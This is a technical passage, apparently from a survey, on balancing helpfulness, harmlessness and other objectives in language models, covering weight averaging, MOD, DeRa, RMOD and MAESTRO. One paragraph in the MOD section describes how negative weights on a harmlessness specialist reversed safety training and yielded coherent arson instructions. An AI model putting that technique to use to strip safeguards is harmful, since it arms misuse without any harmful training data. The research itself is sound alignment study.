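The test was also fairly easy. Outside summarisation, the paired reward models all scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in their architecture and training, so they probably conflicted less than helpfulness and harmlessness do. The merged models were evaluated with the same reward models used to train the specialists, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred the merged models' answers.

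The theory was limited too. Rame and colleagues proved that averaging is close to optimal in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, but described linear mode connectivity as an empirical finding without full theoretical guarantees.

### When the best policy is not among the averages

Shi and colleagues prove that no such guarantee can hold in general. For reverse KL and most other f-divergences, they construct a case in which, for some balance of objectives, no weighted average of the specialists' parameters gives the best policy.

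Their example for reverse KL has three responses, each with a reference probability of 1/3, and three objectives. Objective 1 gives a reward of 1 to the first response and 0 to the others, objective 2 does the same for the second response, and objective 3 for the third. The penalty β is 1. A small two-layer network gives response $i$ the score $a_i c_i$, where $a_i$ is a parameter in the first layer and $c_i$ one in the second. The network then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. The argument has four steps:

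1. The best policy for objective 1 needs scores of (1, 0, 0), which give probabilities of (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). The first specialist achieves this with $a_1=c_1=1$ and every other parameter at zero. The other two specialists do the same in their own positions.
2. Averaging the specialists with coefficients $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$ makes both $a_i$ and $c_i$ equal to $\lambda_i$. The score of response $i$ is therefore $\lambda_i^2$.
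3. Suppose a user chooses objective weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The combined rewards are then also 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the best policy needs scores of $t$, $t+1/3$ and $t+2/3$. Any $t$ will do, because adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.
4. A square cannot be negative, so $t$ must be at least 0. The three coefficients must then be at least 0, 0.577 and 0.816, which add up to about 1.39. But coefficients must sum to 1, so no average works.

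The loss in this example is small. With coefficients equal to the objective weights, the merged policy is (0.272, 0.304, 0.424), compared with (0.230, 0.321, 0.448) for the best policy. The merged policy achieves 87% of the possible improvement over the reference model, measured by reward minus the KL penalty.

The failure also depends on which layers differ between the specialists. If every specialist had $a_i=1$ throughout and they differed only in the second layer, the score of response $i$ would be $\lambda_i$, and averaging would give exactly the best policy. Shi and colleagues make the same point for language models, where averaging the weights is equivalent to combining the models' scores for each token if only a final linear layer differs. The theorem therefore shows that averaging is not guaranteed to give the best policy in every case, but it does not predict how far a real soup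 will fall short.

When a network's scores are linear in its parameters, averaging the weights takes a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities. This matches the best policy under reverse KL but generally not under other divergences. Chi-squared and total variation have the same problem here as in f-DPO: no way of combining the specialists can recover how bad a dropped response was.

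Even when the best policy is among the averages, Shi and colleagues note, the right coefficients may differ from the objective weights.

### Bone Soups

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, respond to these problems by changing both the models and the coefficients. They illustrate the idea with a "model" that has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

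The first reward, $r_1$, is highest at (1, 1) and the second, $r_2$, at (3, −1). Equally averaging the two models specialised for these rewards gives (2, 0), but the best point when the rewards are weighted equally is (2, −0.6), because $r_2$ is four times as sensitive to $y$ as $r_1$. Xie and colleagues train one model on 60% $r_1$ and 40% $r_2$, and another on the reverse. These models are at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their average, (2, −0.58), is almost exactly at the best point.

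For two objectives, let $b$ be the share of the main reward in each model's training mix. (Xie and colleagues call it β, the symbol used here for the strength of the KL penalty.) Training the first model on 60% $r_1$ means that it already represents weights of 0.6 and 0.4. To serve a user with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, Bone Soups finds the coefficients that combine the training mixes into the requested weights:

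$$b\,\lambda_1+(1-b)\,\lambda_2=w_1,\qquad (1-b)\,\lambda_1+b\,\lambda_2=w_2$$

With more objectives, the training mixes form the columns of a matrix $B$, and the solution is $\lambda=B^{-1}w$. The method then moves the merged model slightly further from its starting point, by a distance tuned on validation data.

In the toy example, the approach achieves less than the best possible combined reward. The table shows each method's shortfall with $b=0.6$ and without the final adjustment.

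| Objective weights | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| All on $r_1$ | 0 | 0.87 |
| Equal | 0.90 | 0.0006 |
| All on $r_2$ | 0 | 0.22 |

Bone Soups is nearly perfect in the middle but worse at the extremes, where rewarded soups simply uses a specialist.

Language models did not show this weakness in experiments by Xie and colleagues. On question answering, Bone Soups beat the specialists even on the specialists' own objectives, which they attribute to steadier training. When they trained for factual accuracy alone, KL rose quickly and triggered an early stop. Training on mixed rewards kept KL under better control and led to higher factual accuracy.

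On HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, Bone Soups had a hypervolume (higher is better) of 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for rewarded soups. For two measures of Reddit summary quality, Bone Soups had a hypervolume of 1.12 and rewarded soups had 0.61. The new coefficients were necessary, because using the objective weights directly gave worse results on question answering and was worse than rewarded soups when trading off factual accuracy against completeness. The exact training mix mattered less. Eight randomly constructed mixes all beat rewarded soups, and one matched the average rank of Bone Soups with $b=0.7$.

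Lee and colleagues reran both methods five times while testing a method of their own. They set $b$ to 0.7 and left out the final adjustment, because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set. Bone Soups still had the higher hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives:

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 9.48 ± 0.11 |
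| Humour and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 6.98 ± 0.37 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness (Reddit) | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |

The advantage over rewarded soups therefore does not depend on the extra adjustment.

### Sensitivity to the training mix

Xie and colleagues concluded that the choice of $b$ has little effect on performance, and they chose 0.6 for question answering after short trial runs. Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed on an assistant task at some values of $b$, especially 0.6. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Xie and colleagues tested sensitivity on question answering and summarisation, not on the assistant task. But they show that a value chosen for one task may fail badly on another.

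The formula for the coefficients suggests why. For two objectives, it simplifies to

$$\lambda_1=\frac{w_1+b-1}{2b-1},\qquad \lambda_2=1-\lambda_1$$

The denominator approaches zero as $b$ approaches one half, so small differences between the two models get multiplied by large numbers. The table covers the case where a user puts all the weight on the first objective. The last column assumes that training leaves unrelated errors of equal size in both models' parameters.

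| $b$ | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Error in the merged model, relative to one trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rewarded soups) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 3 | −2 | 3.6 |

Negative coefficients also take the merged model outside the range between the two trained models, where linear mode connectivity gives no assurance that it will perform well. When Shi and colleagues gave ordinary rewarded soups negative weights on harmlessness, the merged model still wrote coherent text with coefficients of 2 and −1, but repeated a single word with 3 and −2. The models in a Bone Soup train on more similar rewards and should lie closer together, so the same coefficients move the result a shorter distance, but the method still has much less room for error at $b=0.6$ than at 0.7 or 0.8.

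## Mixing the predictions of several models during decoding (MOD)

Shi and colleagues proposed multi-objective decoding (MOD) alongside their proof against weight averaging. MOD also starts with one specialist model per objective, but it mixes the models' predictions for each token instead of merging their parameters.

Suppose each specialist $\pi_i$ is the best policy for its own reward $r_i$, and all use the same reference model, KL penalty and β. Then, as in DPO, each reward equals β times the log of the ratio between the specialist's probability and the reference model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

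Putting the weighted sum of these rewards into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_i}=\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

The reference model cancels because the weights sum to one. What remains is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities.

In the running example, equal weights give the full answer a score of $\sqrt{0.784\times0.150}=0.344$. The cautious answer scores 0.265 and the refusal 0.137. Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives (0.461, 0.355, 0.184), which is exactly the MORLHF policy and requires no further training run.

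A plain average of the probabilities gives (0.467, 0.289, 0.244), the same as choosing a specialist by coin toss. This is worse than not training at all, because it lowers the probability of the cautious answer, which has the highest combined reward, from 0.3 to 0.289. The geometric mean raises it to 0.355.

### Other penalties

The same argument works for any f-divergence that lets f-DPO read rewards back from probabilities. With $c(x)$ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, the best policy is

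$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\sum_i w_i\,f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)-c(x)\right)$$

Under reverse KL, $c(x)$ only rescales the result. Under other divergences, it changes the relative probabilities of the responses, and computing it would require summing over every possible response.

Shi and colleagues therefore drop $c(x)$ and justify this with the Legendre transform of $f$, a standard tool in convex optimisation whose derivative is $(f')^{-1}$. They prove that the response with the highest score under the shortened formula has the highest reference probability among all responses whose combined reward reaches some threshold. This holds because $(f')^{-1}$ is increasing, so any response with a higher reference probability and at least as much reward would have scored higher.

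This guarantee is weak because the threshold is the reward of the response with the highest score. In the running example, the full answer has the highest score at equal weights, so the threshold is its combined reward of 1. The refusal also has a combined reward of 1, and the cautious answer has 1.25, so the threshold excludes none of the responses.

For forward KL, the shortened formula is a weighted harmonic mean of the specialists' probabilities. After rescaling, it gives (0.473, 0.338, 0.189) in the running example, compared with (0.459, 0.357, 0.184) for the exact formula. Forward KL would give this approximate policy with a β of 1.46 instead of 1, so the shortened formula acts like a stronger penalty.

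### Whole responses and single tokens

The geometric mean is exact for whole responses, but a model generates one token at a time. MOD therefore applies the formula to each next token and, in its usual form, picks the token with the highest score. The table shows the effect in the two-token example, where the first token only begins an answer or a refusal.

| Equal weights | A: full answer | B: cautious answer | C: refusal |
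|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mean over whole responses | 0.461 | 0.355 | 0.184 |
| Mean at each token, then sampling | 0.475 | 0.366 | 0.159 |
| Mean at each token, then the top token | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As in GenARM, refusals become too rare because the token-level rule does not account for how much the models agree about the text that follows. Here the geometric means of the specialists' probabilities for the two endings add up to only 0.83, so the exact rule would multiply the score for starting an answer by 0.83.

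Taking the top token has a larger effect. On this prompt, MOD then gives the full answer when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.40 and the cautious answer when it is below, and it never refuses. Averages over many prompts can still change smoothly with the weights, because different prompts switch answers at different weights.

The two rules gave very different results in a small experiment with GPT-2, reported in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined the model's predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", looking for names that fit both. Multiplying token probabilities favoured generic openings, which made "a great guy" more likely and "Carl Sagan" less likely. They then compared each rule's scores for the completions with the completions' probabilities after a prompt that asked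 directly for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 for whole-response products and 0.090 for token-level products. The predictions of two fine-tuned versions of one model answering the same prompt probably differ less than the predictions in this experiment, so the gap between the rules may be smaller for MOD.

Chan and colleagues reduce the error with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many partial answers in parallel, weights each one to correct for the token-level shortcut, and periodically replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. The result approaches the exact mixture as the number of parallel answers grows, but more answers require more computation.

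Imperfect specialists are another source of error. Shi and colleagues prove that the mixture's shortfall is at most $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any specialist's log-probability for any response and $C$ is an upper limit on the specialists' forward KL from the reference model. Errors add up over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token could make $L$ equal to 2 for a 200-token answer, and the bound would then be too loose to be informative.

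### MOD against averaging and retraining

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B specialists trained with PPO. On Reddit summaries, MOD generally achieved a better Pareto front than rewarded soups and MORLHF. On the helpful-assistant task, MOD beat rewarded soups on every pair of objectives, but MORLHF was better at balancing harmlessness and humour.

In its best-known result, MOD combined three objectives with equal weights and achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than that of a rewarded soup. The specialists' averages are calculated from their individual scores.

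| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The percentage means little, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. If every score were one point higher, the same gap of 0.05 would be a 3.6% improvement. MOD also had the higher weighted score at six of the nine other mixed weightings, while the soup scored higher at the other three, which put substantial weight on helpfulness.

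More surprisingly, the humour and harmlessness specialists both had higher averages than either mixture. This is consistent with the theory, which maximises reward *minus* the KL penalty. In the running example, the harmlessness specialist also has a slightly higher combined reward than the equal-weights policy (1.10 against 1.09), but its KL is much larger. When specialists conflict, mixing them cancels much of what each has learned. Shi and colleagues did not measure KL in these experiments, because picking the top token leaves no distribution to measure, so it is unclear how much of the difference in averages KL explains.

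They also tested f-DPO specialists trained on BeaverTails under four penalties: reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon, and α-divergences with α at 0.3 and 0.5. MOD generally beat rewarded soups under all four. MODPO, which they tested only with reverse KL, was slightly better than MOD. In the Jensen-Shannon run, the code used the reverse KL rule to avoid numerical problems, so the run doesn't test MOD's formula for that divergence.

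Shi and colleagues also tested MOD with weaker specialist models, which they produced by stopping f-DPO training early. They trained Mistral-7B models for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, combined them with equal weights, and averaged the scores for these three qualities plus correctness and coherence.

| Penalty | Best specialist | Rewarded soup | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 58.95 | 57.78 | 59.52 |
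| Jensen-Shannon | 58.48 | 57.59 | 59.41 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.19 | 54.43 | 56.02 |
| α = 0.5 | 56.85 | 51.71 | 56.39 |

MOD beat the soup each time, but under the α-divergences one specialist alone did better than MOD. Dropping $c(x)$ may partly explain this, because it weakens optimisation for these divergences, as it does for forward KL.

### Different sizes and negative weights

Rewarded soups can only merge models with the same architecture, but MOD can combine models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7B coding model with two 13B models, one trained for safety and the other for general answer quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the mixture beat the coding model by 7.9% to 33.3% on reasoning, mathematics and coding, and lowered the toxicity score from 5 to 0.58.

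However, the coding model is a weak baseline for everything except coding. The mixture scored 44 on mathematics, while the general 13B model alone scored 49.5. The clearest gains were in reasoning (53.0, compared with 49.4 for the best single model) and coding (45.1, compared with 41.7). With nearly equal weights, reasoning rose to 55.7 but coding fell to 22.0, below all three models. The derivation doesn't strictly cover mixing models of different sizes, because they cannot have the same reference model.

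MOD also accepts negative weights, which turn an objective into something to avoid. In the running example, giving the helpfulness specialist a weight of 2 and the harmlessness specialist a weight of −1 raises the full answer's probability to 98%. On BeaverTails, moving from weights of (1, 0) to (5, −4) lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. The model still wrote coherent instructions for arson at weights where rewarded soups no longer produced coherent text. Someone with access to a safety-trained model's probabilities could therefore use them to make another model more dangerous, without any harmful training data.

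MOD is flexible, but it has to keep all the specialists in memory and run each one for every token. The specialists take much less memory if they are low-rank adapters on one base model. They must also share a tokenizer, because otherwise their probabilities would refer to different pieces of text. The sequential Monte Carlo method removes this restriction by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text.

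### Changing β after training

Geometric mixing can also adjust a single objective. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mix a trained model with its own reference model to imitate training with a different penalty. If the model $\pi_\beta$ is optimal for penalty β, the optimal model for penalty β/λ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\beta(y\mid x)^{\lambda}$$

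Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. Values above 1 have the effect of a weaker penalty. For the helpfulness model in the running example, which has β = 1, setting λ to 0.1 and 10 gives exactly the policies for β = 10 and β = 0.1, respectively. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) applies the formula to each token, so it has the same approximation error as MOD.

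Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with retrained models. They trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts with a penalty of β = 0.1, then used DeRa to imitate training with penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. A PaLM 2 model compared summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates generally followed those of the retrained models, even at λ above 1, and both sets of win rates showed that the original penalty was too strong.

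When PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose, it invented content at low values of λ, did well at λ = 2, and at λ = 5 copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. Because DeRa doubles the time and memory needed for decoding, Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a good penalty and then retraining once at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) moves this mixing into training and adds an adapter for adjusting the model afterwards.

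The same formula can offset the cancellation in MOD. Liu and colleagues note that it extends to weighted rewards when the specialists' geometric mean replaces $\pi_\beta$. In the running example with equal weights, setting λ = 10 raises the cautious answer's share from 0.355 to 0.84.

### Following the change instead of the model

Even a perfectly trained policy can prefer the worse of two responses if the reference model strongly favoured it. The equal-weights policy gives the full answer more often than the cautious one, despite its lower combined reward, because the reference model did. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, remove this inherited bias by picking the token whose probability DPO training raised by the largest factor:

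$$\arg\max_{a}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a\mid c)\ge\alpha\max_{a'}\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a'\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far and α is 0.1, so a token qualifies only if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token. Without this filter, the rule could choose a very unlikely token because of a tiny increase in its probability. The rule is equivalent to DeRa with an infinite λ, limited to plausible tokens. When applied to the equal-weights policy, it starts an answer and then makes it cautious, which is the best response.

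Across six datasets and four models, alignment-aware decoding achieved higher reward than greedy decoding, best-of-2 and a baseline that appears equivalent to DeRa with λ = 4. GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers from alignment-aware decoding to OLMo-2-13B's greedy DPO answers 75.2% of the time, but to the DeRa-like baseline's answers only 55.8%.

With a 3B Llama model, human raters preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy DPO in 58.7% of comparisons, whereas the reward model scored it higher in 72%. The study collected 502 human judgements across four baselines. If it divided them evenly, 58.7% is only about two standard errors above 50%. For a 0.6B Qwen model trained on one of the datasets, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy DPO 84% of the time according to the reward model but only 44% of the time according to GPT-4, which suggests that the method can over-optimise. It also gave mixed results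 with PPO-trained models.

### Weights that follow the worst objective

All the mixing rules so far assume that someone has chosen the objective weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, choose them automatically, to protect whichever objective is doing worst. Their method, RMOD, builds on controlled decoding, so it steers one frozen model with value networks instead of mixing specialists. At each step it solves

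$$\max_\pi\,\min_w\;\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[V_i(z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $z$ is the next block of text and $V_i(z)$ is the final reward expected on objective $i$ if the frozen model continues from there. For fixed weights, the best policy is the usual exponential reweighting. Substituting it leaves a convex problem in the weights alone:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac1\beta\sum_i w_i V_i(z)\right)\right]$$

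At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has an expected value at least as high. In the running example, if a block is a whole response, the weights are 0.353 for helpfulness and 0.647 for harmlessness. The policy is (0.353, 0.393, 0.254), and both objectives average 1.10, compared with 1.28 for helpfulness and 0.90 for harmlessness under equal weights.

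This makes the scale of the rewards matter more than before. Adding one point to every harmlessness score would not affect MOD, but here it would raise the weight on helpfulness from 0.35 to 0.77. Son and colleagues normalised the rewards in their UltraFeedback experiment to limit such effects.

In practice, RMOD samples 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, estimates their values, adjusts the weights over several iterations and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. On HH-RLHF with a 2B Gemma model, its lowest reward across the objectives was higher than that of the other methods tested. At all six weightings tested, MOD and rewarded soups did worse than controlled decoding with equal weights. However, neither of those two methods selected each block from 16 candidates.

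The adversarial weights may add little. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD beat the original model on the worse of the two objectives 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for controlled decoding with equal weights. Even if GPT-4o judged all 1,024 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate would be about 1.5 points, as large as the gap between them. By the reward models' scores, RMOD outperformed equal weights with up to ten objectives, although both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

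RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens and equal-weights controlled decoding took 3.14, while the original model took 0.32. When Son and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on RMOD's answers, the fine-tuned model won 57.9% of the time and ran at the original speed.

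## Training one model that takes the balance as an instruction (MAESTRO)

A single model trained to take the objective weights as part of its input could let users change the balance at any time, without the extra computation that decoding methods need for every token. One set of parameters would have to cover every trade-off, so the choice of objective weights used in training matters a good deal.

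### Where the weights enter

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses only supervised fine-tuning. Reward models score every response in a dataset, and the scores go into the prompt. The model then learns to reproduce each response, good or bad, from the question and the scores. A developer can then get a good answer by putting high target scores in the prompt. Few responses in the dataset score well on everything, so in a second stage the model answers prompts with demanding target scores. Yang and colleagues discard any answer below the 70th percentile on every objective and train on the rest.

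Users choose weights, which the method converts into target scores. With two objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score in the dataset as its target, and a smaller weight lowers the target in proportion. In the running example, weights of 0.75 for harmlessness and 0.25 for helpfulness become targets of 2 and 1. No response has this pair of scores, since the cautious answer has 1.5 and 1 and the refusal has 2 and 0. The result therefore depends on how the network generalises. Even so, this conversion worked better than making every target proportional to its weight.

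On HH-RLHF, Rewards-in-Context achieved a better Pareto front than MORLHF and rewarded soups. It took 153 GPU-hours, compared with 1,477 for five MORLHF runs and 623 for the two specialist models used in a rewarded soup. The same reward models supplied the training scores and evaluated the results, which favours a method that learns to reproduce those scores.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the objective weights inside the network. Their low-rank adapters add simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row, to every frozen matrix $\theta_0$:

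$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{8} d_i\,u_i v_i^\top+s\sum_j w_j\,a_j b_j^\top$$

Training sets the columns, the rows, the strengths $d_i$ of eight shared terms and the scale $s$. Each objective has one further term, whose strength depends on the weight the user requests.

Because the weights sum to one, this is a rewarded soup of models that differ in only one term per matrix. Unlike an ordinary rewarded soup, each training step draws random weights and trains the blend itself, so training can correct a blend that performs badly. In the small network that Shi and colleagues used to show that averaging can fail, joint training could find specialists whose averages are all optimal. Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front, but they assume that the adapted network can reach the optimum for every choice of weights, which is the hardest part to establish.

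On BeaverTails with reinforcement learning, Panacea's hypervolume was 915, compared with 517 for rewarded soups. With DPO, where Zhong and colleagues measured how accurately the models ranked pairs of responses, the hypervolumes were almost equal, at 0.322 and 0.319.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which writes the weights into the prompt as text. The method draws random weights, samples two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred, and applies the DPO loss. The label records which response is better but not by how much. For the household chemicals question, the three responses have the same ranking at every helpfulness weight above 0.6, so training at 0.7 and at 1.0 uses identical labels. The model can still learn gradual changes across many prompts, because rankings change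 at different weights for different prompts.

With PaLM 2 models, MO-ODPO offered better trade-offs than rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and reinforcement learning with the same prefix. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce MO-ODPO's wide Pareto front. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B with low-rank adapters, responses barely changed with the objective weights. They attribute this to their setup, since Gupta and colleagues had fully fine-tuned a larger model for longer.

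### An adversary that picks the training weights

Panacea and MO-ODPO draw their training weights from a fixed distribution, and a model can score well on average over that distribution while doing poorly on part of it. If 10% of the draws are difficult balances, a model that loses one point on those and gains one point on the rest still raises its average by 0.8. MAESTRO, a method by Lee and colleagues, therefore changes the distribution during training.

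A MAESTRO prompt starts with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective and the user's question. One test question was which animals a person could hunt for fun. The model listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness. At equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence, and it refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

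The training weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that sum to one. For two objectives it has two parameters, $\alpha=(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$. At (1, 1) every balance is equally likely, at (5, 5) most draws are near the middle, and at (0.5, 0.5) most are near the extremes. Raising one parameter alone shifts the draws towards that objective. The policy maximises the average weighted reward, and an adversary chooses α to minimise it:

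$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

The adversary's distribution over balances changes more smoothly between updates than a single worst balance would, since a single balance could jump from one end of the range to the other. Even when both of the distribution's parameters are at their upper limit of 100, the weights still vary around the middle with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

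Before each policy update, the adversary draws eight sets of weights, has the model write a response for each, and gives each response a score $R_j$. With $B$ for the number of draws and $\bar R$ for the average score, it then computes

$$\hat g_i=\frac1B\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)\Big(\log w_{j,i}-\psi(\alpha_i)+\psi\big(\textstyle\sum_k\alpha_k\big)\Big),\qquad \alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta\hat g_i}$$

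The large bracket is the rate at which the log-probability of draw $j$ increases with $\alpha_i$. The digamma function ψ comes from differentiating the Dirichlet formula. The update makes weights with below-average scores more likely. The learning rate η is 0.1 for two objectives.

If $R_j$ were simply the weighted reward, an objective with large numbers would control the adversary. MAESTRO therefore compares each response with the others in the batch:

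$$\tilde r_{j,i}=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\sigma\big(r_{j,i}-r_{j',i}\big),\qquad R_j=\sum_i w_{j,i}\,\tilde r_{j,i}$$

This is a smoothed rank, close to 1 for a response that scores far above the rest on objective $i$ and close to 0 for one far below.

The running example shows one update, with three draws instead of eight. It starts from α = (1, 1), where the large bracket equals $1+\log w_{j,i}$.

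| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Response | Harmlessness rank | Helpfulness rank | $R_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | Refusal | 0.752 | 0.194 | 0.696 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Cautious answer | 0.598 | 0.500 | 0.549 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | Full answer | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.740 |

The average score is 0.662. The formula gives $\hat g=-0.036$ for harmlessness and −0.003 for helpfulness, so α moves to (1.0036, 1.0003). Future draws will be very slightly closer to the middle and lean slightly towards harmlessness. MAESTRO then draws 64 sets of weights from the new distribution, trains the policy on them with PPO, and repeats the cycle.

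The adversary moves towards the middle even though each response in the table is the best of the three for its weights. When objectives conflict, even a perfect model scores lower at a mixed balance than at an extreme. The adversary selects balances where the model's score is low, rather than those where it is furthest below the best achievable score. Some of the extra training may therefore go to balances that the model already handles well. Measuring this gap would require finding the best achievable score for each balance, which takes a lot of computation.

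### Fixed distributions and new objectives

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO on HH-RLHF with the same training under three fixed distributions. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the best fixed choice. It covered as wide a range as MAESTRO, but MAESTRO had a somewhat better trade-off at every point. For humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst and its front collapsed, while (0.5, 0.5) recovered much of the range. No fixed choice worked well on both pairs, whereas MAESTRO matched or beat all three on each. Gupta and colleagues also found that the best setting for MO-ODPO varied by dataset, with (1, 1) best on HH-RLHF and (0.7, 0.7) best on Reddit summaries.

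The reason the moving distribution helps is less clear. Lee and colleagues observe that scores are lowest at mixed balances, which should push the adversary towards the middle. But a fixed distribution concentrated there did worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO starts with every balance equally likely, so its advantage may come partly from training on a wide range of balances early and a narrower range later. A preset schedule that narrowed the range in the same way without an adversary would be a useful comparison.

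Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to follow stated weights in general. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the prefix, and asked it to balance humour and helpfulness. They also tried the reverse. The transferred models covered most of a front. Their range was four to five times as wide as that of the supervised model they started from when it was given the same prompts.

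This is good evidence that some of the skill transfers, but both pairs include helpfulness. The prompt describes helpfulness as thorough and rich in facts, and humour as brief and casual. A model that had learned to write less as the helpfulness weight fell could cover part of the new front without learning to be funny. A pair with no shared objective would be a harder test.

Without the descriptions in the prompt, MAESTRO covered less of the extremes, especially for humour and helpfulness. The method helps little when objectives barely conflict. With one pair of reward models for summary quality and faithfulness, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every balance, and even separate MORLHF models differed only slightly.

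Sharing one model also changes the effect of the KL penalty. A specialist trains on its own reward at full weight, but a shared model with two objectives trains on each reward at an average weight of 0.5. For behaviour that does not depend on the prefix, the same β is therefore twice as strong relative to each reward. Lee and colleagues improved the HH-RLHF fronts by halving β, but they also doubled the KL target for those runs, which may explain some of the gain.

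### Rewards on different scales

The smoothed ranks may not be essential. When Lee and colleagues instead rescaled each reward by its known range, the fronts hardly changed, so the main advantage of ranks is that developers don't need to know the range in advance. The ranks affect only the adversary. The policy trains on the raw weighted rewards, so the meaning of "80% harmless" still depends on the rewards' scales.

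The problem takes a particular form in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Developers with several rewards usually add them up first. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a project at NVIDIA, show what this can hide. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first earns nothing, the second gets a training signal of 0.71 whether it earns one point or two. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them:

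$$A_j=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{j,i}-m_i}{s_i}$$

where $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $i$ within the group. The signals are now 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for two. A final normalisation across the whole batch keeps their overall size stable.

The next table shows both methods applied to the running example, with one copy of each response in the group and all weights set to 1. It leaves out GDPO's final step.

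| Training signal | A: full answer | B: cautious answer | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.58 | 1.15 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, harmlessness scores multiplied by 10 | −1.13 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| GDPO, on either scale | −0.12 | 0.32 | −0.20 |

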